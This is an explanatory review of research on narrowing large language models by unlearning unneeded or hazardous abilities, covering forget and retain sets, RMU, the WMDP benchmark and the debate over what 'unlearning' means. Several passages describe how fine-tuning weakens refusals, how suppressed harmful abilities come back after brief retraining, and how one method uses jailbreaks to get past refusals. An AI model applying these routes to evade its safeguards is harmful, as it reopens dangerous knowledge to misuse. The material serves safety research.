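# Removing unneeded abilities from large AI models with little supervision

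## What it means to remove abilities a model does not need

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Organisations seldom train one for a single job and usually adapt a general model instead. Suppose a hospital adapts one to answer patients' medical questions. The assistant can explain a blood test, but it can also write code and explain why one pathogen spreads more easily than another, because the general model could already do both. The hospital doesn't need it to write code, and detailed advice on pathogens could do serious harm if someone misused it. Researchers use the term "scoping" for attempts to confine a model to its intended tasks, either by removing its other abilities or by blocking their use.

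Models gain surplus abilities because of how they are trained. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower a quantity called the loss. For a text $x$, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. In the first stage, pretraining, developers lower the average loss over a vast mixture of web pages, books and code, which strengthens any ability that helps predict any part of the mixture. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the diversity of the training data as the main source of a model's abilities. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training on a much smaller set of examples suited to the job.

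Fine-tuning a model on medicine alone mostly leaves its other abilities in place, because the loss on medical examples rewards better medical answers but doesn't penalise the model for still being able to write code. It can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, fine-tuned four small open models on about 52,000 medical instructions and then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rate rose from 18% to 60% on one set of jailbreaks and from 10% to 59% on another, and three of the four models got worse on both sets. Most likely, the medical training undid some of the earlier safety training and left the harmful abilities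 intact.

### Naming what to keep, or naming what to remove

The terms for the two basic strategies, active scoping and passive scoping, date from 2023. In active scoping, developers specify which abilities to remove, and the model keeps the rest by default, as with a blocklist. The hospital would collect examples of malware and dangerous virology (a forget set) and train the model to fail at them. In passive scoping, developers specify which abilities to keep, then remove or block the rest by default, as with an allowlist. The hospital would collect good medical answers (a retain set) and treat anything else as unneeded.

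Active scoping suits a model whose owners want to keep nearly everything it can do. A general assistant that has lost its knowledge of weapons virology should still help a student revise for a biology exam, and nobody could list everything else it should do. The difficulty is specifying what to remove. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which documents, in a corpus of a trillion words or word fragments, taught it the lyrics. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found that forget sets assembled by searching for related text did not suppress the target selectively. The choice of examples determined both what a model could lose and what else was damaged. A skill such as planning a cyberattack is presumably even harder to specify than a song.

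In an MIT master's thesis, Hernandez (2025) argues for the passive strategy because developers cannot anticipate every attack or undesirable ability, so a defence that depends on listing them will have gaps. Removing abilities by default can protect against a danger nobody has thought of, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), provided the danger lies outside the permitted tasks.

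Hernandez takes the idea from computer security, where it is called least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in the 1970s that a program or user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in LevelBlue's *Why Principle of Least Privilege Matters More Than Ever*. For example, a payroll program would get access to only the salary file. Administrators apply the principle by first denying all access, then granting permissions one at a time.

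Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less* that deployed language models almost never limit access the way an operating system does, because every user reaches the same model through the same interface. The analogy is also inexact. An operating system keeps a table of files and permissions, but a neural network has no table of abilities, and the weights that help it write code may also help it explain a prescription. Rauba and colleagues see the main obstacle as deciding what "access" means inside a model and how to limit it. They define access as the internal computation that a request can reach, and they restrict that computation for each request without changing the stored weights.

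Default denial also removes harmless abilities. Sasaki and colleagues trained models to keep medicine and lose everything else. In the largest, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on four medical tests fell only from 51% to 48%, but accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 71% to 0.4%. A hospital may not need its assistant to tutor schoolchildren, but it would need the assistant to work out a child's dose from her weight. A default-deny method is unlikely to preserve that kind of arithmetic unless the retain set includes it.

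In the same experiments, the model also kept answering some general questions about health and biology after training, apparently because it represents them close to medical ones. It stopped answering harmful requests, which lay far from medicine, but those requests came from general jailbreak research, and a test aimed at virology could turn out differently. Siddiqui and colleagues use virology as their example of dual-use knowledge, since vaccine developers need it but it can also help someone synthesise a pathogen. The most dangerous ability the hospital doesn't need may therefore be closely related to the ones it wants to keep. Passive scoping looks weakest in such cases, and a developer may need some negative examples.

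### The task in symbols

Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the altered ones and $D_{\text{in}}$ for the distribution of in-scope examples, those belonging to the tasks that the deployed model should perform. The in-scope loss is

$$L_{\text{in}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Passive scoping asks for weights that satisfy

$$L_{\text{in}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{in}}(\theta_0) + \varepsilon$$

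for some small $\varepsilon$, while performance on every out-of-scope task falls as far as possible. The developer supplies examples from $D_{\text{in}}$ and no list of the other tasks.

The first condition is easy to check by computing the loss on held-out medical examples. The second covers an open-ended set of tasks, so a tester can only sample them, with exams in other subjects or with jailbreaks, and guess at the rest.

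Active scoping avoids the open-ended set by requiring a forget set. Its usual training objective, which the developer minimises, is

$$L(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

The first term lowers the probability of text in the forget set, the second raises the probability of text in the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A passive method has no $D_{\text{forget}}$, so it needs a substitute. Sasaki and colleagues use text generated by the model, reasoning that a model's output reflects what it has learned.

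A developer cannot remove everything except the abilities it lists, because the assistant also needs grammar, ordinary vocabulary and the ability to follow an instruction, all of which come from general text. When Sasaki and colleagues started from random weights and trained on the retain set alone, the resulting models could not produce basic language and scored close to zero. Any workable version therefore keeps a lot of general competence that nobody listed. The model may be able to use it to rebuild part of what the developer removed. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model might recover a dangerous ability by combining harmless facts. They still think removal is worth attempting, because making misuse harder stops most attackers, even if it doesn't stop one with unlimited resources.

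### Refusal, suppression, removal and data deletion

Suppose the hospital's assistant no longer explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Several quite different changes could have produced this behavior.

A model that declines a harmful request may only have learned to refuse. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to decline similar requests but keeps the underlying knowledge. Refusal also depends on context, which attackers exploit by presenting a harmful request as an educational one, and the model tends to refuse some harmless questions too.

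Suppression stops a model from showing an ability that its weights still hold. Refusal, filters on inputs and outputs, and adjustments to a model's internal activity while it runs all suppress abilities. Training meant to make a model forget an ability can also suppress it instead. Sasaki and colleagues had reduced a model's attack success rate to nearly zero, but after they trained it on 400 general-purpose instructions, the rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

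Removal is a stronger result than suppression because the ability is gone from the weights, and restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a stage between the two, in which the model's internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but an attacker can still recover part of it. According to the survey, true forgetting, which would hold even against someone with full access to the weights, remains an open problem. A second survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), finds that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. Suppression might be enough for a hospital that runs its assistant behind its own interface, but not for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune them.

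Data deletion concerns particular training examples, and abilities only indirectly. A patient might demand that a hospital remove her records from its model. The result is judged by comparing it with a model that never saw those records. A model can meet this standard and still diagnose her disease well, because it learned about the disease from other patients.

### The dispute over "unlearning"

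Researchers have used the term "machine unlearning" for nearly all of these outcomes, and in 2026 two groups tried to clarify its meaning in incompatible ways.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "unlearning" for data deletion. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the remaining data. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a probability distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution of updated models to equal the distribution of models trained from scratch on $R$. Approximate unlearning allows a distance of at most $\tau$ between the two distributions. Yoon and colleagues think refusal, suppression, fact editing and run-time filters should go by their own names because they carry no such guarantee. A request to forget bomb-making is a matter of policy, because somebody has to decide whether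 it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the underlying chemistry. Yoon and colleagues also object to benchmarks that count any failure to answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question scores well on these benchmarks, even though a model retrained on $R$ might still answer some of the questions correctly from other data.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "unlearning" in almost the opposite sense. They call data deletion "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour given some examples of it. The terms mirror an older distinction between training, which lowers the loss on a finite dataset, and learning, which lowers the expected loss on the distribution the dataset was drawn from. If $S$ is the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behaviour,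 untraining aims to match a model retrained on $D \setminus S$, while unlearning aims to match one retrained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still classifies the circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars do. After unlearning, it fails on circles and stars in general. The difference matters in practice. They cite experiments on corrupted data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when developers had found only part of the corruption.

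Both groups want every claim tied to a reference model, but they disagree about what can serve as one. Yoon and colleagues hold that a policy defines which behaviour is unwanted, so no precise set of training data determines what forgetting it would mean. Triantafillou and colleagues think the reference exists in principle, even when nobody can list all of $S^{\text{full}}$. The groups also disagree about terminology. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if authors attached a definite guarantee to each. Triantafillou and colleagues find a similar pair, "data" and "concept" unlearning, too vague because it is unclear whether such labels describe the procedure or its result.

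Passive scoping doesn't fit either proposal well. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because these may arise from many different training examples and have no natural subset to delete. For the hospital, $S^{\text{full}}$ would be everything that isn't medicine, and the reference would be a model trained from scratch on medicine alone. Sasaki and colleagues' results with models trained from random weights suggest that such a reference could be nearly useless, though training on a whole medical library would surely work better than training on their instruction set. How much training it takes to relearn the removed abilities seems a more practical measure.

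The value of a scoping method depends on three things. The first is how much guidance people had to supply, counting everything from a domain name to labelled training data. Doing without a forget set can still take work. Sasaki and colleagues avoided the 40,000 harmful examples that most of their comparison methods used, but they still needed the 52,000 medical instructions. The second is whether the ability is really gone or a few hundred more examples would bring it back. The third is whether the method carries over to other models and domains. Sasaki and colleagues tested models with one to seven billion weights, in medicine and mathematics. Results could differ for much larger models, or for a subject such as law, whose boundaries are harder to draw.

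## Choosing the guidance: examples to keep, examples to forget, or only a domain name

People can guide a removal in more or less detail. The hospital could hire virologists to assemble a forget set, search a large corpus for text about pathogens, or give a language model only the word "biosecurity" and have it write the examples. The choice affects the resulting model as well as the cost, since two forget sets meant for the same purpose can produce very different models.

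### How forget-set unlearning works

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses ordinary training on the forget set and, on its own, needs no other data. Most versions add a retain term, which gives the active-scoping objective introduced earlier.

The forget term, the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the forget set, is a problem because it has no minimum. Halving a text's probability lowers the loss by $\log 2$ whether the text was likely or already close to impossible, so training keeps changing the weights, which also produce everything else the model writes.

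*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) measured the damage on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights was made to forget three batches of authors in turn, and its answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. Gradient ascent made the model forget the authors, but by the third batch its score on general facts about the world had fallen from 0.913 to 0.006, or to 0.000 with the retain term added. With negative preference optimisation, overlap on the forgotten authors fell from 0.509 to 0.065, while the score on world facts was still 0.895. That method also uses a retain set, but its forget loss levels off once a text has become improbable, which probably explains most of the difference.

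Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. As a model reads, each layer turns every token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers, its activations, which the later layers use. RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random vector. Later layers can do little with that vector, so the model loses the thread. On retain text, the activations must stay close to those of the original model. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at the chosen layer, the loss is

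$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length one, $c$ sets how far the activations should move along it, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the retain text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the target vector in this form. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, the forget term has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the activations match their target.

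RMU needs a forget set and a retain set. The retain set can be fairly ordinary text, because the original model supplies the activations to preserve, so nobody has to write correct answers. The forget set is harder to choose, since it has to resemble the knowledge the developer wants to remove. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry, even though dangerous and harmless knowledge can overlap inside the model. If this is right, a poorly chosen forget set will damage knowledge well outside its subject.

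### WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge

Comparing forget sets requires a test of what the model has lost. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most researchers now use for dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions alone cost more than $200,000.

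A public test can't include questions about the most dangerous information, because publishing them would help attackers. WMDP instead covers knowledge that leads up to that information, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Li and colleagues removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The hope is that a model that loses this related knowledge will also lose the most dangerous information. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker needs. They don't claim that a model with a high score has it, since a model may know many facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

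Li and colleagues also had to decide which parts of biology to treat as hazardous. They included the engineering of viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy, because they thought wide public access to the details would bring little benefit and could do harm. A hospital that offers gene therapy might choose differently. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest serving the altered model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists.

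WMDP includes its own forget sets. The biosecurity set consists of research papers related to biological threats, and the cybersecurity set consists of passages found by keyword search on the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers now use these expert-made sets as the standard for judging substitutes that take less work to make.

### Starting from a domain name

Guidance can be as little as a single word or phrase. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a domain name into a forget set by having GPT-4o-mini write a textbook on the domain in three stages.

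1. The model names ten subdomains of the domain.
2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, which makes 800 bullet points.
3. For each bullet point it writes five chapters, 4,000 in all. A script then splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The subdomains and audiences add variety. A model given the same request thousands of times tends to repeat itself, and a repetitive forget set covers less of the subject.

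Zhu and colleagues tried the textbooks on two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with RMU and two other unlearning methods. They compared them with the expert-made sets and with two cheap alternatives. One was a list of 20,000 key facts from the same GPT-4o-mini. The other was existing text that they or earlier researchers had filtered by topic. They also removed knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, using excerpts from the books as the comparison. To combine forgetting and damage in one number, they computed

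$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_r - S_f\right),$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the target subject and $S_r$ the average percentage change on three general tests. A higher $U$ is better. Averaged over both models and all three methods, their results come to:

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made set, or excerpts from the novels | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
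| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Filtered text | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |
| List of key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |

The columns have different ceilings, because accuracy can only fall to about 25% and the models knew less about cybersecurity to begin with.

In biosecurity, the experts' set scored higher than the textbook in five of the six combinations of model and method. With RMU on Llama, it cut accuracy on the WMDP questions from 71% to 28%, while the textbook only cut it to 49%. The textbook leads in cybersecurity only because of one combination, in which the experts' set badly damaged Mistral's arithmetic. Without that case, the experts' set is slightly ahead. The Harry Potter result is more convincing, since the textbook beat the excerpts in all six combinations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that synthetic text can work better than the original. One likely reason is that a chapter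 about wizards and potions states facts from across the series, while any one page of a novel contains only a few.

Variety mattered in biosecurity, where dropping all the intermediate stages lowered the average from 17.8 to 14.2. In cybersecurity it made almost no difference.

For the hospital, preserving the model's medical knowledge is at least as important. Mistral initially scored 58% on a set of college medicine questions. After representation rerouting, one of the two other methods, it scored 57% with the experts' set and 47% with the textbook. With text that earlier researchers had filtered by the keyword "Biology", accuracy fell to 23%, no better than guessing. With RMU, however, the experts' set reduced medical accuracy more than the textbook did. A domain name doesn't specify where the domain ends, so the generator has to infer the boundary. The biosecurity textbook, for example,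 includes a passage on the health customs of different cultures.

The guidance also included slightly more than a domain name. Zhu and colleagues ran many settings of each method and chose the best three by their score $U$, which depends on accuracy on WMDP or on a similar Harry Potter quiz. The expert-written questions therefore still influenced the removal, even though no expert wrote the forget set. Someone removing a subject without a benchmark would have to choose the settings some other way.

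### Letting the target model write the examples

A textbook written by an outside model may cover material that the target model never learned and omit material that it did. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead has the target model generate its own forget set. The system, BiForget, first prompts the model to list concepts or characters from the domain, then to write questions, answers and short passages about them, stopping when new samples no longer add much variety. A second stage uses jailbreaks to get past refusals and draw out knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. It keeps question-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign that the model memorised them.

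The resulting sets are small. For biosecurity, BiForget produced 9,196 passages of 128 tokens, against 24,453 in the official set and 20,505 in the textbook. Applying RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with BiForget's set reduced the model's WMDP biosecurity accuracy from 71% to 27%, compared with 28% for the official set. BiForget's set also did less harm to general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell from 64% to 63% with BiForget's set and to 59% with the official one.

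The model's own text worked less well for cybersecurity. The official set gave lower accuracy with all three methods that Xu and colleagues tried. ELM left accuracy at 27% with the official set and 34% with the model's text. They attribute this to the target model, which answered only 47% of these questions correctly at the start and so had less to write down. A model that knows little is less dangerous, but one that can't write a good passage about a topic may still recognise the right answer or act on it in code.

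Comparisons between forget sets also depend heavily on how researchers tune the unlearning method. With RMU on the same Llama model, the textbook recipe left biosecurity accuracy at 49% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 33% in Xu and colleagues' tests. MMLU accuracy also fell much further in Xu and colleagues' tests, to 45% instead of 60%. Neither result measures the quality of the textbook separately from the tuning.

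Better examples can't make up for a bad loss function either. When Xu and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to remove the Harry Potter novels, the model's score on material it should have retained fell to zero with both the original text and BiForget's version, compared with 74.5 for a model retrained without the books.

Sometimes the target is a single fact, such as an entry in one patient's record. If the forget set contains only the sentence that states the fact, the model may just learn to avoid that wording. BiForget has the target model rephrase each statement in several ways. On the smallest TOFU task, this raised the benchmark's forget-quality score, which is higher when the model behaves more like one that never saw the facts. The gain was small for RMU (0.77 to 0.79) and large for OBLIVIATE, another unlearning method (0.08 to 0.92).

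A model that writes its own forget set can also include false facts in it. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tests this on 20 fictional authors, whose 400 original question-answer pairs serve as a check. One automatic method produced 757 pairs. Discarding those whose answers the model did not reliably repeat left 300, and this smaller set matched the original facts better overall, mainly because it contained fewer false ones. Training a model to forget something it never knew uses up part of the update and may disturb knowledge that should be kept. But if each pair holds one fact, the 300 remaining pairs must miss at least a quarter of the 400 originals.

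### Searching the training data

A developer with access to a model's training data could look for the passages that taught it the unwanted material. Jha and colleagues tested how well this works for songs and books, where success is easy to define, using a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters from a work, has at least a 0.001 probability of continuing with the next 100 exactly. Each request covers up to 50 works that the model should stop reproducing while keeping its general skills and its ability to reproduce the other works.

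Finding the relevant text was hard because popular works appear in so many places. In one training corpus, matching strings of at least five words cover 94% of the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". The matches come from at least 147 documents, and elsewhere on the web, copies of the lyrics appear in a computer program and a restaurant review. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd appears in a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

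Jha and colleagues built forget sets with keyword search in two corpora and with exact-match search in one. They also built an unrealistic set from the very passages that the test uses, to see what perfect search could achieve. With SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, they obtained these averages over six models:

| Source of the forget set | Fewer extractable passages in requested works | Fewer extractable passages in other works |
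|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | 21% | 23% |
| Keyword search, later training corpus | 21% | 26% |
| Exact-match search, later training corpus | 22% | 26% |
| The test passages themselves | 99% | 86% |

The searches damaged unrequested works slightly more than requested ones. The perfect set removed nearly all the requested works and most of the others.

The unlearning method affected how much was removed, but no combination of method and forget set was selective. On three of the models, the forget sets built by keyword search of the pretraining corpus removed 11% of the requested passages with SimNPO, 33% with RMU and 98% with UNDIAL, which trains the model to reproduce its original outputs, but with a lower score for the correct next token. UNDIAL also removed 84% of the passages that were meant to stay.

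RMU on Llama-3.1-8B shows most clearly how much the choice of examples matters. Keyword search results and the test passages suppressed the requested works almost equally (97% and 99%), but the model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from about 51% to about 40% after training on the test passages and to only 2% after training on the search results. There were fewer search results than test passages (2,901 against 8,513), so quantity can't explain the extra damage. Presumably the search results contained more miscellaneous text, and RMU scrambled whatever that text had in common with arithmetic problems.

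A skill such as virology has no exact text to search for. But someone removing a skill doesn't need to preserve a thousand similar texts word for word, so the collateral damage might look less severe on a test of broad abilities.

### What retain sets cost

Methods that start from a forget set usually need examples of what to keep as well. Bae and colleagues list the retain sets for four unlearning benchmarks:

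| Benchmark | What the model must forget | Retain examples |
|---|---|---|
| RETURN | Details about real people | 150 |
| TOFU | Invented authors | 3,800 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 817 |
| ScienceQA | School science topics | 1,827 |

The sets are not large, but someone has to collect data of sufficient quality, and each new request usually requires a new set. Bae and colleagues consider this delay serious when sensitive information is already public. This argument favors their own method, which needs no retain set because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and refuses prompts that resemble a stored request.

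Many researchers save work by using general text as the retain set. Zhu and colleagues and Jha and colleagues both used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Jha and colleagues used the same 1,646 rows for every request. This takes almost no effort, but it protects only the abilities needed for encyclopaedia articles. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the forget set consisted of write-ups from hacking competitions. With RMU, Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 50% to under 5%, but its MMLU score didn't change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss. Wikipedia contains few worked sums, so the retain term did little to protect arithmetic. WikiText also contains few song lyrics, which may be one reason why Jha and colleagues' models lost so many songs they were supposed to keep.

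In active scoping, the retain set is a sample of the abilities the model should keep. The model may lose abilities that the sample misses, but it doesn't always. The retain set matters far more in passive scoping, because anything it leaves out is meant to be removed.

### What forget examples alone cannot determine

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that a developer cannot, in general, avoid the trouble of a retain set by using only the trained model and the examples to forget. Their result applies when the goal is data deletion, with a retrained model as the reference.

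A simple learner shows the problem. It takes numbers labelled positive or negative and sets a threshold at the smallest positive one. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 90. Both produce a threshold of 3. Retraining without the example at 3 would move the threshold to 5 for the first dataset and to 90 for the second. An unlearner asked to delete that example has the same information in both cases, so its result will be far off for at least one of them.

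The general argument works the same way. Take $K$ datasets that yield the same trained model but would yield $K$ well-separated models after the same deletion. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest permitted distance between the unlearner's output and the retrained reference, measured by Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. Let $u$ be the largest chance that a reference falls outside the region around its own retrained model. To stay within $\varepsilon$ of all $K$ references, the unlearner must give each region a probability of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-u)^{1/\gamma}$, with $\gamma = (\alpha-1)/\alpha$. The regions don't overlap, so these probabilities can't add up to more than one, and therefore

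$$\varepsilon \ge \log K + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u).$$

The best possible guarantee gets weaker as the number of datasets the model could have come from grows. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers every case.

A learner can avoid the problem by storing more information about its data. For thresholds, with $n$ examples drawn from $N$ possible positions, Radić and colleagues construct a case in which the ordinary model stores $\log(N/n)$ bits about its dataset. To support deleting up to $m$ examples with few unlearning errors, the model needs on the order of $m\log(N/n)$ bits, because in effect it has to store the points that might become the threshold after deletions.

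These results apply to data deletion because it has one correct answer, the retrained model. Removing an ability allows more than one acceptable result. In the threshold example, moving the threshold from 3 to 4 would stop the learner from labelling 3 as positive in both datasets, which might be enough even though it matches neither retrained model. Similarly, the hospital doesn't need its assistant to match a particular model that never read about virology. Any set of weights would do if it lacks the dangerous ability and keeps its medical abilities. Radić and colleagues leave open whether such task-level forgetting requires much less memorisation.

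Forget examples don't specify what to preserve, so that information must come from another source. RMU gets some of it from the original model, by keeping the edited model's activations on retain text close to the original's, but someone must still choose the text.

### The kinds of guidance compared

The sizes below come from the experiments above and are typical only of research on fairly small models. Labels on the pretraining data are left out because developers need them before training the model.

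| Guidance | What a person supplies | Typical size | What goes wrong if it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name, with an outside model writing the forget set | A word or phrase | 20,000 generated sentences (Zhu and colleagues) | Knowledge outside the generator's idea of the domain survives, and harmless neighbouring knowledge may go |
| Domain name, with the target model writing the forget set | A word or phrase | About 4,000 to 9,400 generated passages (Xu and colleagues) | Knowledge that the model has but cannot easily put into words survives |
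| Single facts | The statements to forget | 400 question-answer pairs for 20 authors (*Confess What You Know*) | The model may still give the fact when someone words the question differently |
| Named works and a searchable corpus | Titles, reference texts and access to the corpus | About 2,400 to 6,400 passages for up to 50 works (Jha and colleagues) | Scattered copies and quotations keep the text extractable |
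| Expert forget set | A threat model, chosen sources and filtering | About 24,500 passages for biosecurity (Xu and colleagues) | Dangers that the experts did not foresee survive |
| Retain set for active scoping | Examples of what should survive | 150 to 3,800 examples (Bae and colleagues) | Skills missing from the set may collapse without warning |
| Retain set for passive scoping | Examples of every permitted task | 52,000 medical instructions (Sasaki and colleagues) | Useful abilities missing from the set disappear by default |

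## Training a model to forget everything outside the retain set

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it, but a developer who wants a narrow model might hope to exploit it. The hospital would fine-tune its assistant on medicine and let its coding and virology skills fade, without a forget set or an extra loss term. Whether this could work depends on what causes the forgetting.

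### When fine-tuning erases old abilities

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on the kind of text it learned from earlier. In one of the paper's simplest experiments, a model with two million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. Training on each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. The forgetting disappeared when the model generated its own examples of the earlier tasks before each new task and trained on them alongside the new examples. The network had room for all four tasks, and it lost the old ones only because nothing in the loss protected them.

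A language model can store roughly two to four bits per weight, so a small model trained on a huge amount of text has little room left to learn more. Marek and colleagues compared two models with six million weights each, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalising changes to each model's predictions on text it had written. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

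A lower learning rate, which moves the weights less at each training step, preserves more of the old abilities but requires proportionally more steps to learn the new task.

These findings suggest that a developer could make a model forget by choosing a small, heavily trained one and training it at a high learning rate without any old text. But the developer couldn't choose which abilities it loses. The approach also seems least promising for a large model with spare capacity, which can learn medicine without overwriting much. This is an extrapolation, since most of the models in the study had at most 46 million weights and only one experiment used a model with a billion. In that experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost some accuracy on general knowledge and science when it learned to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. A penalty on changes to its predictions prevented almost all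 of the loss.

Larger models forget unevenly. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on 60,000 instructions, half legal or medical and half general. In the legal experiments, scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by about 4% in the Llama models and 11% in the Gemma models, mostly because of losses in mathematics and code, while the Qwen models held steady. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on a hard academic exam and 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. A hospital or law firm that relied on fine-tuning to make unneeded abilities fade would therefore lose some multilingual ability, which it may well need, and keep nearly all the academic knowledge.

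Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size, which seems to conflict with the results on capacity. But Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, whereas commercial models differ in many ways besides size. Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal mixture with general instructions and saw no systematic change in forgetting. If narrow training data caused the forgetting, the general instructions should have caused less of it.

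The wording of the examples may matter as much as their subject. Earlier work cited in *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) links forgetting to training on text that the model would have been unlikely to write itself. Karan and colleagues gradually rewrite expert answers into versions the model is more likely to write, without changing the content. Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten answers then causes less forgetting. If two hospitals fine-tuned the same model on the same medical content in different words, one model could forget more than the other.

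### Safety training fades sooner than harmful knowledge

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals while leaving the knowledge they guarded available. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several demonstrations of this, including one in which harmless general-purpose data partly undid a model's safety training. In another, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most.

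The retain-only baseline in *Exclusive Unlearning* shows the same effect. Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the retain set without any forgetting term, then tested it on two sets of harmful questions (100 and 217 questions), both plain and wrapped in 20 jailbreaks. As noted earlier, medical training raised the jailbreak success rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 18.1% to 60.3% on one set. It also raised attack success on the smaller set of plain questions from 2.0% to 9.0%.

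The smaller Llama model, with one billion weights, only partly followed this pattern. Its rate on the plain questions more than doubled (from 7.0% to 16.0% on the smaller set), but one jailbreak rate fell from 52.5% to 48.6% and the other barely changed. Jailbreaks already worked on this model about half the time, so it had less protection to lose. Training on mathematics raised the small model's rate on the 100 plain questions from 7% to 61%, but lowered the larger model's rate from 2% to 0%.

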